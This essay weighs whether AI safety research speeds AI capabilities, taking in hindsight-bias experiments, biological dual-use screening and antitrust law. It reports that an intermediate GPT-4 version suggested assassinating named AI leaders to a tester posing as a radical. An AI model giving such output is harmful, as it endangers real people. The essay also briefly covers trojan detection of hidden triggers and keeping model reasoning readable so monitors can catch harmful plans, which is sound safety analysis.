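One reply is that Nielsen's argument conflates two of the meanings of "capability advance". The defender of the near-zero rule conceded that safe systems sell better, but argued that this speeds up AI far less than direct work on capabilities does. He wanted to count only general abilities, partly because people can measure them. Under that definition, much alignment work is separable. He couldn't name a leading model whose accuracy came from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Another participant expected this to change and cited a recent paper on a new model design as an early sign.

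The researcher who had worked on human feedback held nearly the opposite view. He agreed with much of what Nielsen would later say about the facts. Unreliable systems are hard to sell, so any robustness work that succeeds in practice has commercial value, and a company like Google can't easily deploy a chatbot that confidently says false things. But he thought the total effect was small. He guessed that if 10% of researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, they would speed up AI by less than 1%. He thought avoiding all work with such side effects would mean giving up the most realistic approaches to safety in exchange for short delays. His estimate is a rough guess about an average, and human-feedback training may be an important exception.

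The training of GPT-4 offers some support to both sides. According to Guest and colleagues, OpenAI first used human feedback to make the model as helpful as possible, then used it again to make the model less harmful. A tester of the version in between posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, and the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field, whom it named. So developers can separate training for usefulness from training for harmlessness, even when both use the same technique. But OpenAI could hardly have sold the version in between, so the harmlessness training had commercial value too.

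Nielsen seems right that most practical alignment work has some commercial value, but the amount could still vary greatly. A test for picking out techniques would be possible and useful only if some helped sales more than others. Human-feedback training and the study of hidden triggers in models plainly differ in this way.

### Ten lines of research

The table below shows how the tests would have done on a wider range of safety work, including several lines of research not yet discussed. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges. Safe exploration aims to let a system learn by trial and error without doing anything disastrous. An impact measure penalises a system for changing its surroundings more than the task requires, so that a cleaning robot goes around a vase instead of knocking it over. Research on power-averseness tries to stop systems from acquiring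 more power than they need. Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs designed to cause mistakes, and trojan detection looks for hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off.

The capability column shows the result of applying Hendrycks and Mazeika's questions, or Woodside and Hendrycks's verdict where they gave one. The next column shows the answer to the sales question. Both are based on the stated aims and the evidence available at the time, but the answers for debate, safe exploration and impact measures are rougher because they are based on the aims alone.

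| Line of research | Relevant evidence or aim at the time | Flag for capability? | Flag for sales? | Commercial effect so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-feedback training, 2017–18 | Could replace goals that engineers write by hand | Yes | Yes | Large |
| AI-feedback training, 2022 | Faster development without new human labels | Yes | Yes | Large |
| Process supervision, 2022 | Better results on tasks with no measurable outcome | Yes | Yes | Limited |
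| Debate, 2018 | Help people judge answers they can't check alone | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Safe exploration, 2016 | Let robots learn outside a simulator | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Impact measures, 2016 | Restrict what a system may do | No | Yes | Little |
| Power-averseness, 2022 | Expected to make models less useful | No | No | Little |
| Adversarial robustness, 2022 | Lowered ordinary accuracy on images | No | Yes | Disputed |
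| Trojan detection, 2022 | Methods too specialised to help elsewhere | No | No | Little |
| Interpretability, 2022 | No effect on capabilities, but "black boxes" are hard to sell in medicine | No | Yes | Disputed |

The capability questions flag five lines, including both clear successes. The sales question flags eight, also including both, because its criterion is broad. A household robot that breaks vases would be hard to sell, so even impact measures count as removing an obstacle to sale, although in 2016 there was hardly any such product for them to improve.

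Which test did better depends partly on the disputed rows, robustness and interpretability. If both fields turn out to have large commercial effects, the capability questions will have missed two of the four successes and the sales question none. If neither does, both tests will have identified the same successes, but the capability questions will have produced fewer false alarms.

Nobody could have used either test in 2018 to predict that human feedback would matter more than debate. Some of the same people worked on both techniques, and both were supposed to help with tasks that have no ready-made score. They differed in how good the underlying model had to be before the method was worth using, which neither test covers. A better questionnaire would cover how soon models are likely to be good enough for the technique, and whether anybody is already paying for what it would improve. Human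 feedback would have scored badly on both in 2017 and well by 2021, which is roughly how the evidence developed. But anyone adding these questions now would be choosing them with the knowledge of which technique won.

### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A test can fail by missing a technique that becomes a capability advance or by flagging one that doesn't. People tend to remember the misses, but a test can easily avoid them by flagging every technique.

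Suppose that, in a hypothetical set of 12 techniques, 4 became capability advances and a test flagged 8, including all 4 of those.

| | Became an advance | Did not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The test flagged every technique that became a capability advance, but half of the techniques it flagged did not become one. A flag still raised a technique's chance of becoming an advance from one in three to one in two. The absence of a flag was more informative, since none of the four unflagged techniques became an advance.

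How often a flag is right also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all techniques that become advances. If $p$ is the base rate, $s$ the share of advances that the test catches, and $f$ the share of other techniques that it flags by mistake, then

$$P(\text{advance} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

In the illustration, $s = 1$, $f = 0.5$ and $p = 1/3$, so half of the test's flags are right. If the same test is applied to 200 safety projects, of which only 10 will become advances, it flags those 10 and 95 others. Fewer than 10% of its flags are then right, even though $s$ and $f$ have not changed.

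Nobody knows what share of safety research becomes capability advances. The ten lines of research above are not a representative sample, because all of them are well known and two were included because they succeeded. A sample of ordinary safety papers from 2016 to 2022 would surely contain a smaller share of major advances, perhaps much smaller. The share also depends on the definition of an advance. Nielsen's definition includes anything that makes AI more acceptable to customers. Under that definition, the share could be above one half and flags would usually be right, but they would concern effects too small to act on.

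Four successes are also too few to show that a test never misses. A test that catches 70% of advances will catch four out of four about a quarter of the time, because $0.7^4 \approx 0.24$.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to the flag. If labs abandon every flagged project, then in the 200-project example they would give up 95 harmless projects to stop 10, and would lose whatever safety value all 105 had. The test can therefore be indefensible as a ban. If a flag only prompts a closer look, the same test may be well worth using as a first screen, even though about nine in ten of its flags are wrong.

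### One technique of 2026

A fairer trial of the tests would use a technique whose outcome is still unknown, such as not rewarding a model's written reasoning. This practice is meant to keep the reasoning useful for spotting harmful plans.

Withholding reward from a model's reasoning looks harmless on Hendrycks and Mazeika's questions. It gives the model no obvious new ability, and none of the general goals on their list describes it well. Developers also seem to lose little by it, since training on final answers works without any reward for the reasoning. But unrewarded reasoning can be hard to read, as DeepSeek found with R1-Zero.

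To apply Ren and colleagues' method, researchers would need a benchmark that measures how often a monitor catches bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning. They would then compare scores on it with capability across many models. The correlation could be positive or negative, because more capable models might explain themselves more clearly or might solve the same problems while writing less down. A more direct experiment would train one model twice, with and without a reward on its reasoning, and compare the monitor's success and the model's ordinary test scores. Researchers should also ask users which version they prefer, since InstructGPT's main gains were in people's preferences.

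The answer to the sales question is different. Companies want AI agents that can work for hours without a person watching, and a customer who can't check every action may pay for a monitor that catches most of the bad ones. If the difficulty of checking keeps agents out of some kinds of work, readable reasoning removes an obstacle to selling them. So the practice is flagged for sales but not for capability, like interpretability in 2022.

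With a base rate of 5% and the illustration's error rates, the sales flag alone would put the chance of a major advance at about 10%. That seems about right or a little high, because any developer can adopt the practice immediately, so it would give nobody much of a lead. A reasonable forecast as of October 2026 is that by the end of 2028 the practice will have had almost no effect on test scores and a modest effect on how much unsupervised work customers give to agents. The forecast will be wrong if companies start to advertise readable reasoning as a main reason to buy their agents.

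If rival companies studied the practice together, what they exchanged would matter more than the topic. Sharing results on how often monitors catch bad behaviour would help everyone's safety work and reveal little. Sharing the reasoning itself would reveal more, because a competitor could train a model on it, as Vicuna's developers did with ChatGPT's answers.

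## How far does hindsight distort the verdict?

Anyone reading the research plans of 2017 today already knows that human-feedback training succeeded. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. Experiments since the 1970s give a rough idea of how large the error is and what reduces it.

### Knowing how the war ended

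*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes the classic experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran in 1975. He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same account with an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the real one. For three of those groups, the sentence was false.

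| Outcome | Estimate by students told nothing | Estimate by students told this had happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff repeated this with other stories and other students. The students rated the reported outcome as more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

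Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentions that British officers learned caution only after severe setbacks. Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 for those who thought the Gurkas had won and 4.28 for those told nothing.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the result but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, he asked students to guess what others who didn't know the result had answered, and the error was 8.7 points. The students either didn't notice the effect of what they knew or couldn't undo it.

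Fischhoff also expressed the effect in odds:

$$\text{odds in hindsight} = k \times \text{odds in foresight}$$

The multiplier $k$ averaged 1.96, ranged from 1.2 to 3.5, and was generally larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. Suppose a well-informed reader in 2018 would have given human-feedback training a 10% chance of changing the industry. Multiplying the odds by 1.96 raises that to about 18%, and multiplying them by 3.5 raises it to 28%. An error of this size makes an unlikely outcome seem more plausible, but it is too small to explain why the outcome would seem obvious in hindsight. The error could be larger outside the laboratory, because Fischhoff's students spent half an hour on events that didn't concern them, while people who argue about human feedback have lived with ChatGPT for almost four years.

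Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people. FORRT's replication page, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, gives their result as $d = 0.60$, where $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference, and an effect of only $d = 0.12$ when they combined all the comparisons. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but its design and wording are so similar to the Brazilian study's that the two may report the same data.

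The average over many studies lies between these results. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 effects from 95 studies and found an average $d$ of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If estimates follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give a higher estimate than one who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions. An earlier analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a $d$ of about 0.35, and called the effect small.

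### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Someone looking back can make three separate mistakes: misremembering their own forecast, thinking the outcome was bound to happen, and thinking they could have foreseen it.

A 1972 study measured how people misremember their own predictions. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Many events they had originally considered nearly impossible did happen, but they remembered almost none of these as surprises.

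The three mistakes don't always occur together. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* describes an experiment in which people's memories of their expectations shifted towards the outcome by 7.2 points. But the same people rated the outcome 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable than before. So when Habryka remembers giving warnings, he could be mistaken about what he said even if he is right that the danger was foreseeable. Someone could also be right that human-feedback training was inevitable even if nobody in 2017 had good reason to expect it.

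Changing one's mind after the event is sometimes justified. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four nearly identical wars, two of which the Gurkas won. When the judge learns that they won a fifth, the estimate of their chances should rise, from two in four to three in five if the judge simply counts. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, argues that courts have no systematic way of treating outcomes as this kind of evidence. ChatGPT's success is likewise some evidence that the technique had better prospects in 2017 than its sceptics believed, but it is not evidence that they had a reason to think so at the time.

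### The bridge operator

Juries often have to judge what somebody should have foreseen. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how well people do this. They had 76 Stanford students watch slides and listen to a half-hour recording by actors. One group's recording was a hearing about whether the city of Duluth should pay someone to operate a drawbridge in winter, in case ice and debris collected under it and caused a flood. The other groups heard much the same testimony as a trial. The city had not hired the operator, a flood had damaged a bakery, and the owner was suing.

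All the students had to apply a rule from the American judge Learned Hand. If a precaution costs $B$ and would prevent a loss $L$ that has probability $P$, leaving it out is negligent when

$$B < P \times L$$

Temple Law's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that 24% of the students who didn't know about the flood would have required the operator, compared with 56.9% of those who knew. These shares fit 6 out of 25 students and 29 out of 51. With groups this small, the true gap could plausibly be from about 11 to 54 percentage points.

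Hand's rule helps explain how a modest bias can reverse a verdict. Suppose the operator costs $100,000 and the flood would cost $1 million. The city should then hire the operator if the probability of a flood is above 10%. Someone who would have estimated 7% without knowing about the flood would not hire. If knowing about it roughly doubles the odds they assign, their estimate rises to about 13%, and the decision not to hire looks negligent.

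People may also judge a decision harshly just because it turned out badly, even if they agree on how likely the bad outcome was. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* treats this as a separate error, called outcome bias, and *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) describes a replication of the experiment that introduced it. Someone who thinks ChatGPT started a dangerous race could therefore call the 2017 research reckless while accepting that its authors had little reason to expect the race.

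Patent law offers a closer parallel. An invention doesn't deserve a patent if it would have been obvious to a skilled person at the time, but examiners and courts judge this after they have seen the invention. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), lists patent evaluation among the fields where researchers have implicated hindsight bias, and the legal scholar Gregory Mandel has studied the problem experimentally. An examiner should worry about this bias when judging human-feedback training, because each of its parts was already familiar in 2017 and the combination is easy to imagine once somebody has described it.

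### Applying this to human feedback

Because human-feedback training succeeded, people ask whether its success was predictable, but few ask the same kind of question about impact measures. Comparing human-feedback training with techniques that had little commercial effect corrects part of this distortion, although anyone choosing those techniques now already knows how they turned out.

The same selection affects how people read old papers. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who accused historians of "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". The 2017 footnote about a robot's backflip and the 2018 remark about bottlenecks in deployment stand out today much as the officers' caution stood out to students who thought the British had won. Readers at the time had about as much reason to notice that the system never got past the first level of Q*bert.

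Remembered warnings have a similar problem. Suppose a forecaster warned about 20 safety techniques and one became a commercial success. If people remember only that warning, the forecaster's record looks perfect when it is one in 20. Scoring Habryka's remembered warnings would require knowing what else he warned about and how confident he was each time.

People who worked on the technique may make the opposite mistake and understate what they foresaw. If speeding up AI was harmful, it is convenient to believe that nobody could have known. Some people have good reason to fear harsh judgment. Bernstein and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight*, describe how an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public of an earthquake that killed 300 people. (An appeal court later cleared the scientists.)

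It is hard to tell how much such motives matter. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham concluded that the bias probably comes mainly from how people think, not from what they want to believe, but students judging a war in Nepal had no stake in the answer. ChatGPT's makers also have conflicting motives, since a founder may enjoy being surprised by success or prefer to have seen it coming. Recollections deserve more weight when they reflect badly on the person who offers them, so Christiano's admission that he may have done a lot to accelerate AI should count for more than his view that others would have developed the technique anyway.

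### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, and Kamin and Rachlinski cite studies in which asking people to try harder or rewarding them for unbiased answers didn't work either. In the meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, studies that tried to reduce the bias didn't find smaller effects than studies that didn't try.

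**Considering other outcomes** has worked better in some experiments. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff described scientific experiments to people and told some of them the results. Those who knew the results found them less surprising. Asking them to explain how an experiment could have come out the other way reduced the bias but didn't remove it. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication of the main finding, with 608 people and an effect of 0.40. In Kamin and Rachlinski's study, however, the judge told one group of jurors to beware of hindsight and consider alternative outcomes, and their answers didn't differ significantly from those of the other jurors.

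People may still be able to recover part of their earlier view. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, had people judge the same events several times. Participants' estimates fell again when they were told to judge with foresight after being told to judge with hindsight. This suggests that anyone reassessing human feedback should write out in detail how the technique could have failed. For example, contractors might have kept rewarding copied summaries, or supervised fine-tuning might have worked so well that nobody bothered with reward models.

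A dated, written forecast lets other people check what the forecaster expected. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) recorded forecasts about attempts to repeat 28 published studies. People betting in a market expected 70% of the attempts to succeed, and survey answers implied 65%, but only 16 (57%) did. The evidence that forecasters could tell which attempts would succeed was only suggestive. Without the record, many forecasters might now remember expecting roughly the actual result.

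Writing a plan down doesn't seem to change how expected the result feels afterwards. Many scientists preregister their studies, which means they record their questions and planned analysis before they see any data. Blank, Bernstein and colleagues, in *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, report that preregistration was unrelated to hindsight bias. According to Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, they asked 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences how expected their results were, and the correlation between their answers and preregistration was −0.01. A dated forecast therefore mostly helps readers, who don't have to rely on the forecaster's memory.

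Kamin and Rachlinski think that keeping jurors ignorant of the outcome may be the only way to eliminate hindsight bias, but it is hard to hide from a jury that an accident happened. Some scientific journals, however, decide whether to publish a study from its introduction and methods, before anyone knows the findings. Lakens describes these articles, called Registered Reports, in *Preregistration and Transparency*.

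It would be hard to find an AI researcher who hasn't heard of ChatGPT, but one could give scientists from other fields unlabelled research proposals from 2016 to 2018, including many that came to nothing, and ask which would matter commercially. They would know less than an expert did at the time, so their failure to pick human feedback wouldn't prove it was unpredictable. If they did pick it, somebody would have to check that they hadn't recognised it. A language model trained only on text from before 2018 might be a better evaluator, provided no later text had accidentally been included in its training data.

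### Evidence that survives

Results published before the outcome need the least correction for hindsight. OpenAI had published the ratings for its summaries by September 2020, and later events did not change them. Hindsight can still lead a reader to give those ratings too much weight, so the safest claims are about what someone who also took the failures seriously would have concluded from them. The same applies to the 2018 remark about bottlenecks.

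What people did before the outcome is also evidence of what they expected. OpenAI's staff say ChatGPT's success surprised them, whereas people usually remember having expected what happened. The company's lack of preparation for the launch supports their account, and it would be harder to misremember than a feeling.

If somebody finds the online part of Habryka's discussions with Christiano, its dates and wording will be better evidence than either man's memory of them.

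No document can prove that human-feedback training was inevitable. The best evidence comes from groups that were working on something similar before they could know it would succeed, such as those at Darmstadt and MIT in 2019.

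## How well have biologists predicted which research would prove dangerous?

Biologists have tried for more than two decades to identify dual-use research in advance. In biology, this means research done for a good purpose whose results could also help someone do harm. Journals, funders and review boards recorded many of the biologists' judgments at the time, so hindsight can't alter them as it alters memories.

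### A deadlier mouse virus

Much of this effort goes back to a result with mousepox, a virus that doesn't affect humans but is closely related to smallpox. Australian scientists modified the virus to make a contraceptive vaccine for controlling pest mice. In early 2001 they reported that the modified virus killed many mice, including some they had immunised. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, describes the resulting fear that someone might make smallpox deadlier in a similar way. According to Nowak, in *Killer virus*, the team made the deadly virus by accident.

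In September 2001, Müllbacher and Lobigs argued in *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted* that the result was foreseeable. They also wrote that it is generally hard to predict how modifying a virus will change its virulence or which species it infects. The two claims are compatible, since an expert who can't predict most such changes may still have good reason to expect a particular one. But they made the argument after the result was public, so hindsight bias could have affected their judgment.

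The Australian team later supported part of the argument. According to Rappert, they said earlier work by others had already indicated how to make viruses deadlier but had attracted little attention. If so, evidence of the danger was available, but hardly anyone was looking for it. In 2017, by contrast, there was little published evidence that human-feedback training would advance AI capabilities.

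### The Fink report's seven categories

*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), the report of a US National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, proposed a more systematic approach. It named seven kinds of experiment that existing laboratory-safety committees should review before work begins. Most of them still appear in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which also lists seven because it combines resistance to treatment and escape from detection into one entry.

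| Fink report: research that would... | 2026 policy: research that could lead to... |
| --- | --- |
| make a vaccine ineffective | weaker immunity or a less effective vaccine |
| make a microbe resistant to useful drugs | resistance to useful prevention or treatment |
| make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent | more harmful effects |
| make a pathogen spread more easily | greater stability or easier spread |
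| change which hosts a pathogen infects | a change in the hosts or tissues it infects |
| help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection | escape from detection |
| help turn an agent or toxin into a weapon | (no direct equivalent) |
| (not listed) | a population more susceptible to the agent |
| (not listed) | the return of an eradicated or extinct agent |

The mousepox result, which fits the first and third rows, was already known when the committee wrote its list. In the next famous case, in 2005, scientists published the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus and a reconstruction of the virus itself. The last row of the table covers this work, but none of the Fink categories clearly does, because bringing back an extinct virus doesn't require making it any worse than it was.

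### The influenza papers of 2011

In late 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* reporting that a modified bird flu virus could spread through the air between ferrets. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the US government had set up in 2004 on the Fink report's recommendation, advised the journals to publish the papers without certain details. A group of 40 flu researchers began a year-long moratorium.

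In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting heard information that wasn't public and favoured publishing the papers in full. The board met again in late March and reversed its advice. It now supported publishing revised versions of both papers, although its vote on one was 12–6. It said new information had made immediate misuse look less likely and the public health benefits greater.

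Those are good reasons to change a recommendation, but one board member doubted that they were the real ones and complained, in a letter that reached the press, of a bias towards finding a way out of a difficult situation. The board said it had relied on a framework it wrote in 2007, but as Rappert points out, that framework set out who should review such research, not how to weigh future harms against benefits.

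Both experiments were finished by the time the board saw them. Its members were judging the likely effects of publication, so we can't tell from this case whether they would have picked out the two projects from a set of proposals.

### US policy from 2012 to 2026

The US government responded in March 2012 with an oversight policy for "dual-use research of concern". Because almost any biology can be misused, the board had coined this narrower term in 2007 for work whose results someone could directly misapply. A 2014 policy gave research institutions duties, guidance in 2017 covered potential pandemic pathogens, and a 2024 policy combined oversight of these pathogens and dual-use research of concern.

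In May 2025 an executive order suspended federally funded work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. The July 2026 policy replaces all earlier ones. It bans federal funding for research that seeks or achieves one of the seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if serious harm to society could follow. Research that merely has the potential to achieve one can be funded only after an independent board finds that it falls outside the ban.

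As of early October 2026, most of this system doesn't exist. Agencies have until 18 October to set up the board and until mid-November to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to create their own review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force in the meantime.

### How much did screening catch?

Rappert collected the few figures that journals and funders had released.

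| Who screened | What they screened | Flagged | Rejected over security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | Not given |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–08 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 | None |
| Wellcome Trust, to the end of 2006 | Grant applications, total not given | 3 | None |
| Wellcome Trust, 2009 to early 2014 | Grant applications, total not given | 2 | None (both failed on scientific merit) |

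One of the two journal publishers flagged about one submission in 5,300. The other, Nature, flagged 28 of about 74,000, or one in 2,600. These rates could mean that dangerous research is rare or that editors missed nearly all of it. If one in 1,000 of Nature's submissions deserved a flag, there were about 74, and the editors missed at least 46 of them even if all 28 flags were right. If only one in 10,000 deserved a flag, there were about seven, and at least 20 of the 28 flags were false alarms.

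Several surveys suggest that there was more potentially dangerous research to find. In 2007 the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science asked scientists whether worries about bioterrorism had led them to change their research. Nearly one in six said yes, though only 16% of those contacted completed the survey, and worried scientists were probably more likely to answer. In *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, a survey of US institutions, 28 of 54 respondents at government institutions said their workplace did what they considered dual-use research of concern. An institution may run hundreds of projects, so the rate per project could still be low, but these answers suggest that editors should see such research more often than once in thousands of manuscripts.

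Many journal editors weren't looking for dangerous research. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey in which only 12 of 155 life-science journals had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. One editor had handled such manuscripts without having heard the term "dual-use".

Rappert also thinks reviewers weighed benefits and risks unevenly. They usually assumed that research would bring benefits, but anyone who saw a risk had to substantiate it.

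Nobody can directly count how often biologists failed to foresee a danger, because there have been too few biological attacks to show which papers would have helped an attacker. The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) institute that distributed much of the money for US biodefence research reportedly said that the NIH had never concluded in hindsight that it had funded or published something improperly. This is only mildly reassuring, because the agency was judging its own decisions. Later officials took a stricter view of some of the work. In the commentary *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) concludes that the new ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

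### Do expert reviewers agree?

In an experiment reported in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess up to four real projects from a student competition in engineering organisms. The participants answered questions adapted from the US government's guide, then rated each project's overall risk from 1 to 5. On two projects the experts' ratings covered four of the five points, and overall their ratings of the same project varied as much as the students' did.

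The reviewers also said which of eight precautions each project needed, from extra training to stopping the work. Two experts who had assessed the same project agreed on a given precaution about 60% of the time. This is close to what chance would produce. The experts recommended 2.43 of the eight on average, or about 30%, and two people who each said yes at random 30% of the time would agree with probability

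$$0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.58$$

The calculation is rough because it treats all eight precautions alike, and experts agreed more about drastic ones such as stopping a project. Even for those, a committee's membership could matter a lot. Two of the eight experts who assessed one project wanted to stop it. If a quarter of all experts would say the same, there is about a 24% chance ($0.75^5$) that a randomly chosen committee of five would include nobody who initially favoured stopping the project.

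Greene and colleagues warn that their figures may exaggerate the problem, because the projects were borderline cases and the reviewers, unlike real committees, couldn't confer or question the scientists. But the experts also disagreed about the field as a whole. Their estimates of the share of current synthetic biology with the potential to be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3% to 100%. If the lowest estimate applied to Nature's submissions, there would have been about 2,200 to flag, roughly 80 times as many as the editors found. Synthetic biology may be riskier than biology in general, and the experts may have used the term more loosely than the editors, but neither seems likely to explain such a large gap.

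### Listing agents or judging results

The older US policies required review mainly when a project involved both a listed agent or toxin and a listed kind of experiment. This rule is easy to apply, and two institutions should usually get the same answer, but it can miss dangerous work that falls outside the lists. None of the four student projects would have required review under the 2014 or 2024 policy, although a separate group of experts had thought them worth reviewing. One of the projects made a fungus deadlier to cockroaches. The competition's organisers regard it as a near miss and tightened their rules afterwards.

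The 2026 policy drops the list of agents and instead requires experts to judge whether a project has a "non-trivial likelihood" of producing one of the seven outcomes. That phrase excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no numerical threshold, so if one committee sets it at 1% and another at 10%, a project with a 5% chance goes to review at one university and not at the other. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) identifies a second distinction that is hard to draw, between a "substantial risk", which rules out funding, and "potential", which only triggers review.

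The reviewers in the experiment rated the cockroach fungus the least risky of the four projects, which suggests that expert judgment won't always catch risks that lists miss.

A list of agents that are dangerous to people would have left out mousepox. A test of expected results would have depended on whom the government asked, since the team apparently didn't expect a deadlier virus, but Müllbacher and Lobigs thought somebody should have. The new policy deals with this partly by relying less on prediction. Scientists must keep reassessing their work, and if it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If the US government had been paying for the mousepox work, that rule would have applied as soon as the mice began to die.

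The number of flagged projects will probably rise a good deal from 2027, whether or not reviewers get better at prediction. An institution that fails to report dangerous work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, and the new board may audit up to a quarter of the statements declaring that a project raises no concern. Under the old system, scientists had more to lose by flagging their own work than by staying silent. The ASM, a professional society for microbiologists, objects that the new categories are so broad that shutting down the research they cover will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

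### How far the comparison with AI holds

In both fields, the effect of a result depends on what other people do with it later. Rappert notes that it is hard to blame a single paper, because discoveries build on each other and somebody can usually show that earlier work pointed the same way. The 1918 influenza papers came at the end of a long series of funded and published studies, which reviewers could have examined well before the final manuscripts reached a journal. He suggests assessing whole lines of research instead of single experiments. This approach would have suited human-feedback training, since the strong evidence came three years after the first paper.

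The poor record of biological screening doesn't imply that forecasts about AI techniques have to be as bad, because the two fields have different kinds of use to predict. Biologists fear deliberate misuse, and to estimate its probability they would need to know the skills and intentions of people who hide both. The second use of human-feedback training was an ordinary product that companies sell openly. A forecaster can study a product's customers, and within a few years everybody can see whether the forecast was right.

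Biology and AI safety also warrant different thresholds for review because the stakes differ. A 0.1% chance of contributing to an attack that would kill a million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths and clearly justifies a careful review, whereas a 0.1% chance that a safety technique will improve a chatbot does not. People who believe that faster AI progress could itself be catastrophic will see less of a difference.

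Biology's main means of enforcement, withholding government funding, would also have had little effect on human-feedback training, because the companies that did most of that work didn't depend on federal grants. Even in biology, the US government concedes in its 2026 policy that it would need new legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research, including privately funded work.

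## Does antitrust law judge joint research by what was expected or by what happened?

Unlike conditions on federal grants, antitrust law also applies to companies that pay for their own research. US courts and agencies have no single rule for judging agreements that turn out differently from what the parties expected. Judges deciding whether a company owes damages have tended to look at an agreement as it stood when the parties made it, while agencies deciding whether to step in look at its current effect on competition.

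### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every contract "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover almost any contract, since someone who promises to sell a car to one buyer can't sell it to another. Courts therefore read it as banning only unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers, are illegal per se, which means that a court condemns them once somebody proves they exist, without looking at their purpose or effects. *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000), which described how the FTC and U.S. Department of Justice enforced the law, gives a less obvious example. Two of the only three makers of car carburettors agree that one will supply models for even-numbered years and the other models for odd-numbered years. They save some design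 costs, but they combine no staff, factories or knowledge, and car makers now have two suppliers each year instead of three. The agreement is illegal per se despite the savings.

Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. According to the guidelines, the agencies started with the nature and purpose of the agreement. If that raised concerns, they usually examined market shares, how freely the partners could still compete with each other, and how easily newcomers could enter the market. They considered benefits only if they found likely harm, and counted only those that the agreement was reasonably necessary to achieve.

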